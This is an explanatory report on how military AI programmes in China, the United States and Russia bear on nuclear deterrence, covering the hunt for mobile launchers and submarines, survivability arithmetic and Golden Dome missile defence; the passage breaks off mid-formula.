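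The clearest link between AI and nuclear weapons is in Chinese research papers. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China is also testing AI to help its own missiles get past defences. Some of the studies came from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, whose researchers are closer to the high command than university professors are. The studies are good evidence of what worries Chinese specialists but weak evidence of what American AI can do, and they do not show that Beijing has approved more warheads in response.

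The US Department of Defense ties China's nuclear build-up to a 2027 goal that the PLA calls "strategic counterbalance". By this account, the PLA considers itself weaker than the US military and wants enough nuclear strength to deter the United States from intervening in a war. The explanation does not include AI, so AI and nuclear weapons appear in the same modernisation plan, but as separate items.

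### The American programme

The United States has published more about its plans than China has, and has used more of its military AI in war. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and make sure America led in military AI.

The strategy required new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects", including work on drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles, were to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026. Officials had 180 days to add permission for "any lawful use" to AI contracts. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, which does not reliably do what its users intend.

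No single figure covers military spending on AI. For the 2026 financial year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which it listed separately for the first time. Much of that is for airframes and hulls, and the sum excludes AI for offices and intelligence analysis. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. China publishes no total comparable to the Pentagon's request.

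In the war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, the American military reportedly used AI on a large scale to select targets for the first time, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This is much stronger evidence of adoption than anything in the Chinese tenders. A Chinese analyst comparing the two countries could reasonably conclude that the United States was leading in the military use of AI.

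The push for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that a hostile power might exploit.

The courts have disagreed about it. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

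The Pentagon has a serious argument, because elected governments, not companies, normally decide how a country fights within the law. The appeals court majority also accepted that a supplier able to influence its model after delivery was a security risk. Anthropic argues that a developer knows better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and that existing law does not adequately cover machines that can select targets or sift through millions of people's records. The restrictions it wanted did not concern nuclear command. They would have worked like a *human in the loop* rule for some conventional weapons, imposed by contract, and the government punished the company that asked for them. Other developers will have noticed the punishment, and the Chinese government presumably has too.

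### The Russian programme

Russia's military AI has grown mostly out of the war in Ukraine. Jamming cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, so both armies want drones that can finish an attack without that link. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a Russian drone, the V2U. It said the drone could search for and choose targets using an Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer board. Unlike a tender, recovered hardware shows that Russia has put a system into the field. But the Ukrainians chose what to publish, and the hardware does not show how often the drone hits the right target.

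Russia created a separate branch for unmanned forces in 2025. Its Defence Ministry has also been introducing Svod, which combines information from drones, satellites and other sources for commanders at the front. Putin's remark in December 2026 about AI in the command of troops probably refers to such work. These programmes are narrower than the American or Chinese ones and rely heavily on foreign parts. According to the US Department of Defense, Chinese state-owned companies have supplied Russia's arms industry with semiconductors, radars and sensors.

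Russia can offer combat experience in return. According to the Pentagon, the PLA has tried to quickly incorporate lessons from Ukraine about autonomous platforms into its forces and training, but the Pentagon does not judge how far it has succeeded. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge. It argues that wars short of a clash between great powers probably speed up competition in military AI, because everyone can see what works in them.

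Russian drones and command software have little to do with nuclear forces, except for Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Russia has not disclosed how much of Poseidon's steering depends on AI.

### How competition can shorten testing

Competition could create a cycle that speeds up the adoption of military AI. A government would read about a rival's programme and set a deadline that leaves less time for testing. The rival would then read about the rushed system and set its own deadline. There is some evidence for each step, but the cases come from different offices and years.

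The link between rivals and deadlines is the best documented, at least as a stated motive. Hegseth presented his strategy as a way to stay ahead. According to the Russian state agency РИА Новости, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned in August 2026 that China could overtake the United States technologically and endanger its economic and military superiority. Probasco and colleagues argue from the Chinese tenders that the PLA's short timelines should push Washington to buy faster. Their study came out a month after Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot have prompted it. Officials who want quicker procurement also have domestic reasons, including long-standing frustration with the Pentagon's own rules, and can use China to argue persuasively for changes they already wanted.

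It is harder to show that deadlines have reduced testing. Thirty days leave little time to examine a new model, especially for rare failures. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the office that oversees operational weapons testing by about half, but he cited duplication and cost, and the cut came eight months before the AI strategy. The PLA's contracts of three to six months are ambiguous as well, since a small, cheap prototype can test an idea before the PLA spends more. Kempkey and her colleagues call wartime pressure to rush AI into use plausible but "highly conditional", and point out that armed forces also want weapons that behave predictably.

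In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report in the spring of 2026 described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. According to the CNN account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

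CNN's account rests entirely on four unnamed sources. Two described armed troops preparing to board, and one used the phrase "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding, a Chinese military response and then an escalation to nuclear war. No nuclear forces were involved, and CNN's account does not show that the January strategy led the analyst to use the chatbot. It does show how quickly a false report can travel up a chain of command in wartime. People stopped the operation just before it was due to begin.

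Research on office workers and other civilians helps explain why nobody caught the error earlier. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. Requiring a person to approve each decision offers less protection if that person has stopped checking.

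A missile strike on an Iranian school in late February killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators blamed an analyst's note that others had missed and computer systems that did not exchange data, The Decoder reports, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. Officials now hope that AI will close those gaps, so an accident in a hurried war can become an argument for adopting AI faster.

According to Stanciuc, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States make nuclear decisions in 90 seconds or less instead of 15 to 30 minutes. Whether or not the figure is realistic, a Chinese official who believes it has a reason to ask for faster Chinese systems, and an American official who reads about those systems will have a reason to ask for faster American ones.

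### Why armies may adopt AI slowly

Military organisations often take years to absorb a technology, and much of the evidence suggests that China's military will too. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and the Chinese phrase "peace disease" describes what long inactivity does to an army. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with officers from several countries who have encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Most of the officers declined to be named.

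In an earlier review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare, Bresnick found Chinese defence experts describing technical obstacles that could keep the PLA from getting the full benefit of AI. Software also may not make up for weak officers as hoped, because an officer who cannot judge a situation unaided will struggle to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

The United States has had no less difficulty with military AI. Nearly nine years after Project Maven began, some of the military's targeting systems still could not share a warning about a school with one another. To connect such systems, the military has to agree on data standards, retrain staff and settle disputes between services, and better AI models do not remove the need for this work.

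This argument is stronger for large systems that have to work together, such as the PLA's planned network of sensors and weapons, than for small tools. An analyst can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without a change in doctrine, and drone units in Ukraine have adopted new software within weeks because their survival depended on it. Militaries may therefore adopt AI fastest in the uses that receive the least testing and supervision.

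Slow adoption of military AI may not reassure nuclear planners. A missile submarine or a field of silos takes years to build and stays in service for decades, so planners have to guess what a rival's AI will be able to do in the 2040s, using the rival's current software only as a starting point.

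## Whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines

Every large nuclear arsenal depends partly on hiding. Missile silos stay in one place, so their owner has to assume that the enemy knows their coordinates, but missiles on trucks or in submarines are safe only while the enemy does not know where they are. Nuclear planners worry that a rival's future AI could find them, because AI is good at picking a few objects out of a mass of confusing data.

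### How launchers and submarines stay hidden

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on heavy trucks, known as mobile launchers. The United States does not, because Americans would not have accepted nuclear weapons on their highways, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the hunt for hidden weapons in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in November 2025. Lalwani said that launcher crews park under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. They drive between hiding places in short bursts, preferably at night or under thick cloud.

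Seawater protects submarines by blocking radar almost completely, so a searcher has to listen for them. Only low-pitched sound travels far under water, the ocean distorts it on the way, and merchant ships add more noise every year. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide (Stefanick, *Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025).

American missile submarines patrol alone, with tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean open to them, and rely on staying hidden for protection. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear and leave from ports close to American allies. Stefanick writes that they therefore stay near home in protected areas called bastions, such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where aircraft, surface ships and mines can threaten any American submarine that follows them.

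### From a sensor to a strike

An attacker has to detect an object, recognise it as a launcher or a submarine, keep track of it, pass its location to a commander with a weapon in range, and hit it before it moves away. If any step fails, the target survives. An attacker who succeeded nine times in ten at each of the five steps would destroy only 59 per cent of targets.

AI adds least to sensing. Software can suggest where to point a satellite next, but it cannot find a truck that was inside a tunnel when the image was taken.

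AI helps most with recognition. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite images, radio intercepts and aircraft data than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them and use the pictures to train recognition software.

Even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose it recognises 95 of the 100 launchers in a region and mistakes only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. If the region has a million lorries, the software would raise 1,095 alarms, of which 1,000 would be false. Analysts could check the alarms against radio traffic or other images, but the launchers could move in the meantime. Armed forces do not publish the error rates of such software. The nearest public evidence concerns a different target, secret nuclear weapons programmes.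 Allison and Herzog (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that combining heat images with AI has shown early promise in detecting these programmes, but that deliberate concealment still makes it hard for software to find the sites on its own.

Tracking is expensive because some sensor has to watch the target almost all the time. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated several constellations of radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness. He estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and planned attacks against model forces based on real ones. He found that tracking launchers would require 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system.

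Pimpale argues in the blog series *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make large satellite constellations affordable and speed up their design. This is a reasonable objection to any argument that rests on cost alone, but it weakens MacDonald's conclusion less, because cheaper satellites would still have to cope with the countermeasures.

AI can also help militaries pass on a target's location faster, for example by automatically matching each target to the nearest available weapon. This depends on whether the military's systems can exchange data, which some American targeting systems could not do in the war with Iran. The time the strike itself takes depends mostly on distance and speed. A land-based missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a mobile launcher can drive a long way in that time.

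### How far a launcher can get

The area in which a launcher could be hiding grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. If it can drive in any direction at speed *v*, then after time *t* it is somewhere inside a circle with an area of π(*vt*)². At 60 km/h, that area is only about 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, but about 11,300 square kilometres after an hour.

Most unclassified studies assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, according to Winter-Levy. To get a rough idea of how many it would need, assume that one warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres, and ignore the gaps between neighbouring circles of destruction:

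| Time since last sighting | Distance the launcher could cover | Area to search | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 100 |
| 60 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 km² | 400 |

The middle row shows why flight time matters. Even if the attacker knew a launcher's exact position at the moment of firing, the launcher could be anywhere in 2,827 square kilometres when the warheads arrived half an hour later. At 100 warheads per launcher, all 1,770 deployed American warheads would cover 17 launchers. An attacker therefore needs weapons launched from much closer, or a way to track the launcher and correct the warheads' aim during the flight. If AI cut the delay from an hour to ten minutes, the number of warheads needed would fall by a factor of 36.

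The defender can use the same arithmetic. A launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster trucks among the simple countermeasures. Similarly, if a country with 100 launchers adds 300 convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to attack all 400 targets.

Real launchers follow roads, and roads bend, so a launcher that drives 60 kilometres may end up only 45 kilometres from where it started. That shrinks the circle it could be in from 11,310 to about 6,400 square kilometres. A sparse road network also helps the attacker. A launcher confined to a single valley road could be anywhere along a 120-kilometre stretch after an hour, and about 20 warheads would cover all of it. In a flat, populated region with a road every few kilometres, the restriction to roads barely reduces the number of nuclear warheads an attacker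 needs, although it does narrow the area the software has to search. Mountains and forests make launchers easier to hide because they block the slanting view of a radar satellite and offer places to dig tunnels.

A mobile missile launcher may be easier to find from its crew's habits than from its shape. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares the hunt for mobile targets with the phone apps that American car insurers offer in exchange for a discount. The app records speed, braking and routes, and the insurer can work out from the pattern whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken argues that AI can likewise combine data from hacked phones, drones and sensors in space to track and destroy moving targets. The comparison is useful because a missile brigade needs fuel, food and guards, all of which leave traces. But drivers agree to carry the app, whereas a missile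 crew can leave its phones at the base, change its routes and send out a false convoy.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

The wars with Iran are the best public test of hunting for mobile launchers. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, notes that earlier attempts against Iraq, in 1991 and 2003, achieved little. It describes Israel's air campaign against Iran in June 2025 as arguably the first to destroy an enemy's mobile launchers on a large scale. The Israeli air force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers in the war that began in February 2026.

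Published survival rates vary. On 11 March 2026, after less than two weeks of fighting, Israel's chief of staff said that about two-thirds of Iran's launchers had been destroyed (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). The destruction of launchers then seems to have stalled. *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says the launcher count had barely changed in a week of heavy bombing, even though the attackers had destroyed 80 per cent of Iran's air defences.

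In early April, after five weeks of war, American intelligence estimated that Iran still had about half its launchers, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. This was higher than the Israeli figure for March. One possible reason is that the American total may include launchers that strikes had buried without destroying, as CNN reported. The distinction between buried and destroyed launchers matters to nuclear planners because a buried launcher might be usable for retaliation a month later, even if it cannot be used immediately.

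Between a third and a half of the launchers thus survived, although the attackers controlled the sky, had weeks to search, and could wait for a launcher to fire and reveal its position. A country trying to disarm Russia or China would have minutes or hours, would face working air defences, and would have to find the launchers before they fired. It would have one advantage over Israel, since a nuclear warhead does not need an exact location. AI helped to choose targets in this war, but the published counts do not separate the launchers it helped to find from those that drone crews or agents found without it.

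### Listening for submarines

In theory, submarines are easier to find than they were ten years ago. Researchers can now use ordinary undersea internet cables as microphones by measuring tiny strains in the optical fibres. According to City St George's, University of London, a single cable across an ocean could in principle detect a submarine passing above it. Unmanned surface vessels with sonar and magnetic sensors could patrol in large numbers because they are cheap. AI would combine these faint signals and pick out a pattern that a human operator would miss.

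China is building such a network in the western Pacific. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. In a joint exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines while sharing tracks and ocean data in real time. The exercise showed that the two navies can connect their equipment, but following an American missile submarine that is trying to stay silent is much harder. The Chinese tenders for AI that can pick out submarines from sonar recordings suggest that the navy does not consider this problem solved.

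Specialists disagree about whether missile submarines can stay hidden. The subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study from the ANU National Security College in Australia, warns that the task of keeping them hidden "may be insuperable". The newest detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), considers it highly unlikely that a threat to them will appear in the coming decades. It examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual.

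Stefanick explains that every sonar operator, human or machine, has to decide how faint a sound should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more quiet submarines but also causes more false alarms from whales, fishing boats and random noise. AI can improve this trade-off but can't remove it. The range at which passive sonar can detect submarines appears to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines have become quieter faster than the software has improved.

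Navies can respond with active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. The pulse also alerts the submarine's crew to the search, and coatings on the hull absorb part of the sound. The defender can add false signals, for example by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Once a searcher has found a submarine, the area it could have moved to grows more slowly than it would for a missile launcher on land. A submarine moving quietly at 10 km/h could be anywhere in 314 square kilometres an hour after contact, while a launcher could be anywhere in an area that size after ten minutes. After a day without contact, however, the submarine's area would be about 181,000 square kilometres, and a submarine can stay submerged for months. The attacker also needs a ship, aircraft or submarine close enough to strike.

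The United States has fewer attack submarines to hunt missile submarines than it once did. Stefanick counts 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In a war, the navy would also want them for sinking ships, striking targets on land and protecting supplies. Even if AI told commanders roughly where Russia's 13 missile submarines and China's six were, they would have to send scarce attack submarines into defended waters to attack them.

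Stefanick also expects new sensors to help the defender more than the attacker. A country can install and repair listening equipment much more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's. Russia and China could use improved sonar to hear American attack submarines approaching their bastions well before the United States could use it to follow every Russian and Chinese missile submarine. He concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least twenty years. His argument is weakest for a country that loses control of its home waters early in a long war, because a bastion protects submarines only while the country can defend it.

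*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) studies how a warmer ocean affects the hunt for submarines, since temperature alters the path of sound through water. It also notes that new submarine projects take decades, so a navy could spend a fortune on the wrong weapon if it wrongly expects submarines to stay hard to find. Abandoning the ocean as its best hiding place, in the mistaken belief that submarines will become easy to find, could be an equally serious error.

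### The case that hiding is getting harder

Fears about the survivability of nuclear arsenals are older than today's AI models. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was undermining every state's ability to hide and protect its arsenal. They reasoned that more accurate missiles endanger hardened silos, which pushes countries to hide their weapons instead, and that better remote sensing then makes the hidden weapons easier to find. They advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article in the same journal in *New Era or New Error?* (2018), an exchange that included Lieber and Press.

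AI became central to the debate soon afterwards. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research institute, held workshops with nuclear and AI experts and published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018. They warned that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040, and that its effect might depend as much on what rivals believed it could do as on what it could actually do. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, argued that the search for mobile missiles was spreading from conventional war into the nuclear arena. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) considered a future in which new sensors and data analysis expose both launchers and submarines, leaving no state sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

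These works make a good case that hidden missiles and submarines are becoming easier to find. Sensors have multiplied, software now examines images that nobody used to have time for, and Israel has destroyed more mobile launchers than earlier air forces could. The works are less convincing about how far this change will go, because they give more attention to improvements in searching than to how the side hiding its weapons will respond.

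Geist later put more emphasis on how AI could help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argued that AI could thicken the fog of war, because states can use it to design decoys and false signals that fool a rival's algorithms. He also co-wrote a RAND report on AI and future warfare (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which treats hiding against finding as one of four basic competitions that AI could change, along with quantity against quality, central against dispersed command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. The report recommends that American forces use deception. A launcher brigade could do the same, for instance by sending out cheap driverless trucks that move and stop like real launchers.

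Many countermeasures need no advanced technology. A country can cover stretches of road with netting so that satellite images do not show which stretch hides a launcher. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, although Lalwani calls this provocative and unlikely in peacetime. A state far behind in AI can take most of these measures, which weakens the idea that a rival's lead in software alone would expose its weapons.

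The side hiding its weapons does not always adapt in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Soviet designers and commanders were slow to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create a similar temporary advantage. He adds that even during those decades the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in a single attack.

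### How many weapons need to survive

The number of warheads that would reach their targets in a retaliatory strike is roughly

arriving warheads = *N* × *s* × *r*

where *N* is the size of the force, *s* is the share that survives the first strike, and *r* is the reliability of the survivors, meaning the share that work and reach the target. A country with 600 warheads, a survival rate of 10 per cent and a reliability of 90 per cent could deliver 600 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 54 warheads. (Interception of the surviving missiles would reduce this further.)

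Under this formula, an attacker would have to destroy more than 99.8 per cent of the same force to bring the expected number of arriving warheads below one. If 1 per cent of the force survived, about five warheads would arrive, each able to destroy much of a city. If half survived, as American intelligence estimated for Iran's launchers, 270 would arrive.

The attacker would also have to destroy everything at almost the same time, because the first explosion would warn every other crew. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large enough lead in AI could let an attacker combine the necessary steps, including finding and sinking all the submarines within minutes, destroying the mobile launchers, and preventing the victim from firing as soon as its sensors detect the attack.

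An attacker that must destroy several targets is less likely to destroy them all than to destroy any one of them. Suppose it had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each of China's six missile submarines. It would sink all six only 74 per cent of the time. In the remaining 26 per cent of cases, at least one submarine would survive, with up to twelve missiles. Assuming independence can mislead in either direction, because a sensor that worked might expose all six submarines at once, while a hidden flaw in it might cause the attacker to miss all six.

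As Winter-Levy notes, nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real targets, so the attacker would discover any flaw only during the attack itself. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A sensible president would doubt it. An attack would be tempting only if the software worked and the president were willing to risk losing several cities if it failed on first use.

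### Why fear of better search can be enough

The argument that a disarming strike will remain impossible only partly reassures the states most likely to be targeted. They must decide how many weapons to order, and a modest loss of survivability affects that decision.

If better searching lets the rival destroy 95 per cent of the force in the example instead of 90, the survival rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent and only 27 warheads arrive instead of 54. To get back to 54, the country needs 1,200 warheads, twice as many as before.

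China could decide to build more warheads even if the survival rate never falls. Suppose Chinese planners believe there is a one-in-five chance that American AI will cut the rate to 5 per cent by 2040, and a four-in-five chance that it will stay at 10. On average they would still expect about 49 warheads to arrive, slightly fewer than the 54 they expected before. But if their orders are to guarantee 54, they have to plan for a rate of 5 per cent and build an arsenal of 1,200. They also have to order the warheads years before they can know whether the American software works.

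Planners on all sides have reasons to think this way. The Chinese military studies that Buckley reviewed express this worry about American AI, and the United States has the same concern about China. Acton and Panda (2026) write in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that Chinese surveillance with advanced AI could end up threatening American nuclear forces, especially submarines, or "at least appearing to threaten" them. The appearance of a threat may be enough to justify a budget request.

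Fear about survivability can affect the risks states take as well as the number of weapons they build. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Less confident states may take greater risks, such as being ready to launch on warning.

Building more warheads is sometimes a poor response to better search. If a new sensor can find every launcher of a certain type, it can also find any added launchers of that type, and extra warheads on the same six submarines are lost if the submarines are destroyed. The country could instead raise the survival rate, *s*, with more decoys, more tunnels or quieter submarines. In the example, restoring *s* to 10 per cent would have the same effect as adding 600 warheads and would probably cost far less.

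Governments may still prefer warheads to decoys and camouflage. Both sides can count warheads, but China and Russia cannot be sure that American AI has not learned to detect missiles under camouflage netting. A government also has to keep secret how well its decoys work, which makes them hard to use as a public threat.

New silos can also lead the other side to want more warheads. Acton and Panda write that American planners generally assume they need two warheads for each enemy silo. If China added 100 silos out of fear of American search software, the United States could decide it needs 200 more deployed warheads to target them. Those warheads would lower the share of China's force expected to survive an attack, even if the software never found a missile truck.

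## Missile defence and the weapons built to defeat it

A missile that survives a first strike still has to get past the other side's defences. If AI made those defences much better, a country could lose confidence in its second-strike force even if nobody found its missile trucks or submarines.

### From launch to interception

A defence can attack an ICBM in three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. Infrared satellites can easily detect the flame, and the missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, but an interceptor has to be very close to reach it in time. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere, and an interceptor can protect only the area around its own base.

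The steps are much the same in each phase. Satellites detect the launch, and radars or other satellites track the objects and predict their paths. Software picks out the warheads, and a person or a computer assigns interceptors to them. Each interceptor then steers itself towards its target, usually to destroy it by collision. If there is time, the defence checks the result and fires again at any surviving warheads.

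Warheads are hardest to pick out in midcourse. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon can fly beside a warhead throughout this phase. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. In 2000 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, was already suggesting a slower schedule for national missile defence to allow time to develop technology to tell warheads from decoys, according to the American Institute of Physics.

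Suppose a defence has 60 interceptors and fires two at each object, so it can attack 30 objects. If every incoming missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, the defence can deal with three missiles if its software cannot tell warheads from decoys, and 30 if the software recognises every decoy.

### Where AI enters, and how much of it is real

That tenfold difference explains why companies promote AI for this task. Osborn's *Industry pursues AI for Golden Dome homeland defense* describes algorithms that compare sensor readings with a large database to separate targets from decoys. The idea is reasonable, but the companies promoting it want contracts. The software also needs examples to learn from. The United States has data from its own tests, but Russia and China have good reason not to reveal their best decoys before a war.

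AI could also help assign interceptors, although ordinary software can already match weapons to targets. Defense One (2025) reported that officials at a missile defence conference in August 2025 raised the idea of "AI-enabled fire control" without explaining what it would mean in practice. It also reported that some parts of missile defence, such as target warning, already use AI. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would supervise the firing instead of taking an active part in it.

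The pressure to automate the decision to fire is greatest in the boost phase, because a person would have only a minute or two to check and approve a shot. A mistaken interception is far less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, but an automatic system could still shoot down a rocket carrying a satellite.

The US Army plans to test AI and autonomy in its ground-based fire control after 2026 and would start by listing what human operators do at each terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). AI might also coordinate satellites, each of which passes over a missile quickly and has to hand its track to the next. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI more modestly, as a tool for operators who have too much information.

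The best-documented use of AI is therefore in warning, though few details are public. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the American programme, did not mention AI when he described his plans to the Senate in April 2026.

Russian and Chinese planners may still worry about these defences, because satellite images can show 60 interceptor silos but not whether the interceptors could stop three missiles or thirty. They may prefer to assume the higher number.

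### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a new national missile defence in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. His order called for protection against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". That was a large change. Guetlein told the Senate that the United States had for decades relied on a limited defence against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

The plan combines existing weapons with new ones. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* lists a land-based version of the navy's Aegis system, the army's THAAD interceptors and the short-range Patriot. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports that a new ICBM interceptor had passed two tests by August 2026, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

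The most disputed part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. To reach a missile during its boost phase, they must orbit 300 to 500 kilometres up, where each one spends most of its time out of range of any given missile field. The CBO assumed a defence that could fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together. Keeping those 20 interceptors in range at all times would require 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one in range. They would fall out of orbit after about five years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's figure of $743 billion for this layer over 20 years.

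The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that the whole system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion up to 2035. The conservative American Enterprise Institute estimated $3.6 trillion, according to Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026).

These estimates cover different periods and systems. Guetlein complains that outsiders "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon had told outsiders little about the system. The Golden Dome office first briefed the CBO on 24 September 2026, four months after the CBO published its estimate. The CBO suggested that Guetlein's system might be smaller than the one in Trump's order, or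 that other budgets might pay for some of it.

Guetlein now appears to be planning a smaller system, at least at first. On 17 September he said that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing weapons to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed the first ground tests for orbital interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

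The first large tests of Golden Dome checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The programme's deputy director later said the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details.

Funding is a more immediate problem. Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. The Pentagon requested another $17.5 billion, most of it through reconciliation, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to get that money. Senators from both parties wanted better information about the system, and Angus King asked "who is protected and who isn't?" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

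In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion in ordinary funding for Golden Dome and demanded an independent cost estimate (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The Pentagon still aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028. A former defence official doubts that the programme will outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

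### How many warheads a defence can cancel

In the earlier example, a country with 600 warheads could deliver 54 after a first strike, because 10 per cent survived and 90 per cent of the survivors worked. A defence that intercepts a share *d* of them reduces the number again:

arriving warheads = *N* × *s* × *r* × (1 − *d*)

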